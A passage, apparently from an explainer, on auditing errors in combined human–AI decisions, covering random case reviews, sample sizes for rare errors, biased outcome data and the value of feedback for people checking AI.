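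The clinic could also have her ask about the patient's history or refer doubtful cases to a specialist, instead of overruling the diagnosis. It can use routing to find which of its present arrangements works best, but not to find out whether it could design a better one.

### Finding the errors that nobody caught

However a clinic divides the work, some errors will go unnoticed, including those that both the doctor and the program make. To estimate how many, the clinic can have an expert review a random sample of finished cases without knowing the earlier answers. The sample has to include cases where the program was confident and cases where everyone agreed. The audit of Los Angeles debt cases was a similar check on finished decisions.

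An expert can estimate an overall error rate by auditing a few hundred cases. If she finds 6 errors in 200 cases, the true rate is probably between 1 and 6 percent. If she finds none in 300, it is probably below 1 percent. Rare problems are harder to find. The invented tumor makes up 2 percent of the high-confidence spots, so a sample of 200 would include about four. A tumor one-tenth as common would probably not appear, which is a reason to sample more heavily from unusual patients.

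The expert also needs more time or better evidence than the people she is auditing had, such as a second opinion or a biopsy. Otherwise she may repeat their mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with their database and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12. They examined only disagreements, so they could not have found errors that the model and the database shared.

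Sometimes the truth emerges later without an audit, as when a cancer appears between screenings or a borrower stops paying. These outcomes cost little to collect, but they can take years to appear, and earlier decisions determine which ones anyone sees. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Noti and Chen's data included only defendants whom judges had released, since someone held in jail can't break the terms of release. Agarwal and colleagues point out that doctors order definitive chest tests partly on the radiologist's recommendation, so a patient whom everyone wrongly cleared may never have one. A clinic can reduce this problem by following up a random sample of the patients it cleared, for example by photographing their spots again after a few months.

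People may also get better at checking AI if they later learn whether decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when participants got this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than either person or AI alone when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. One possible reason is that people need to see what an AI's explanations look like when it is wrong before they can use them to judge it. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so researchers would have to vary the feedback within one experiment to test whether it was the cause.
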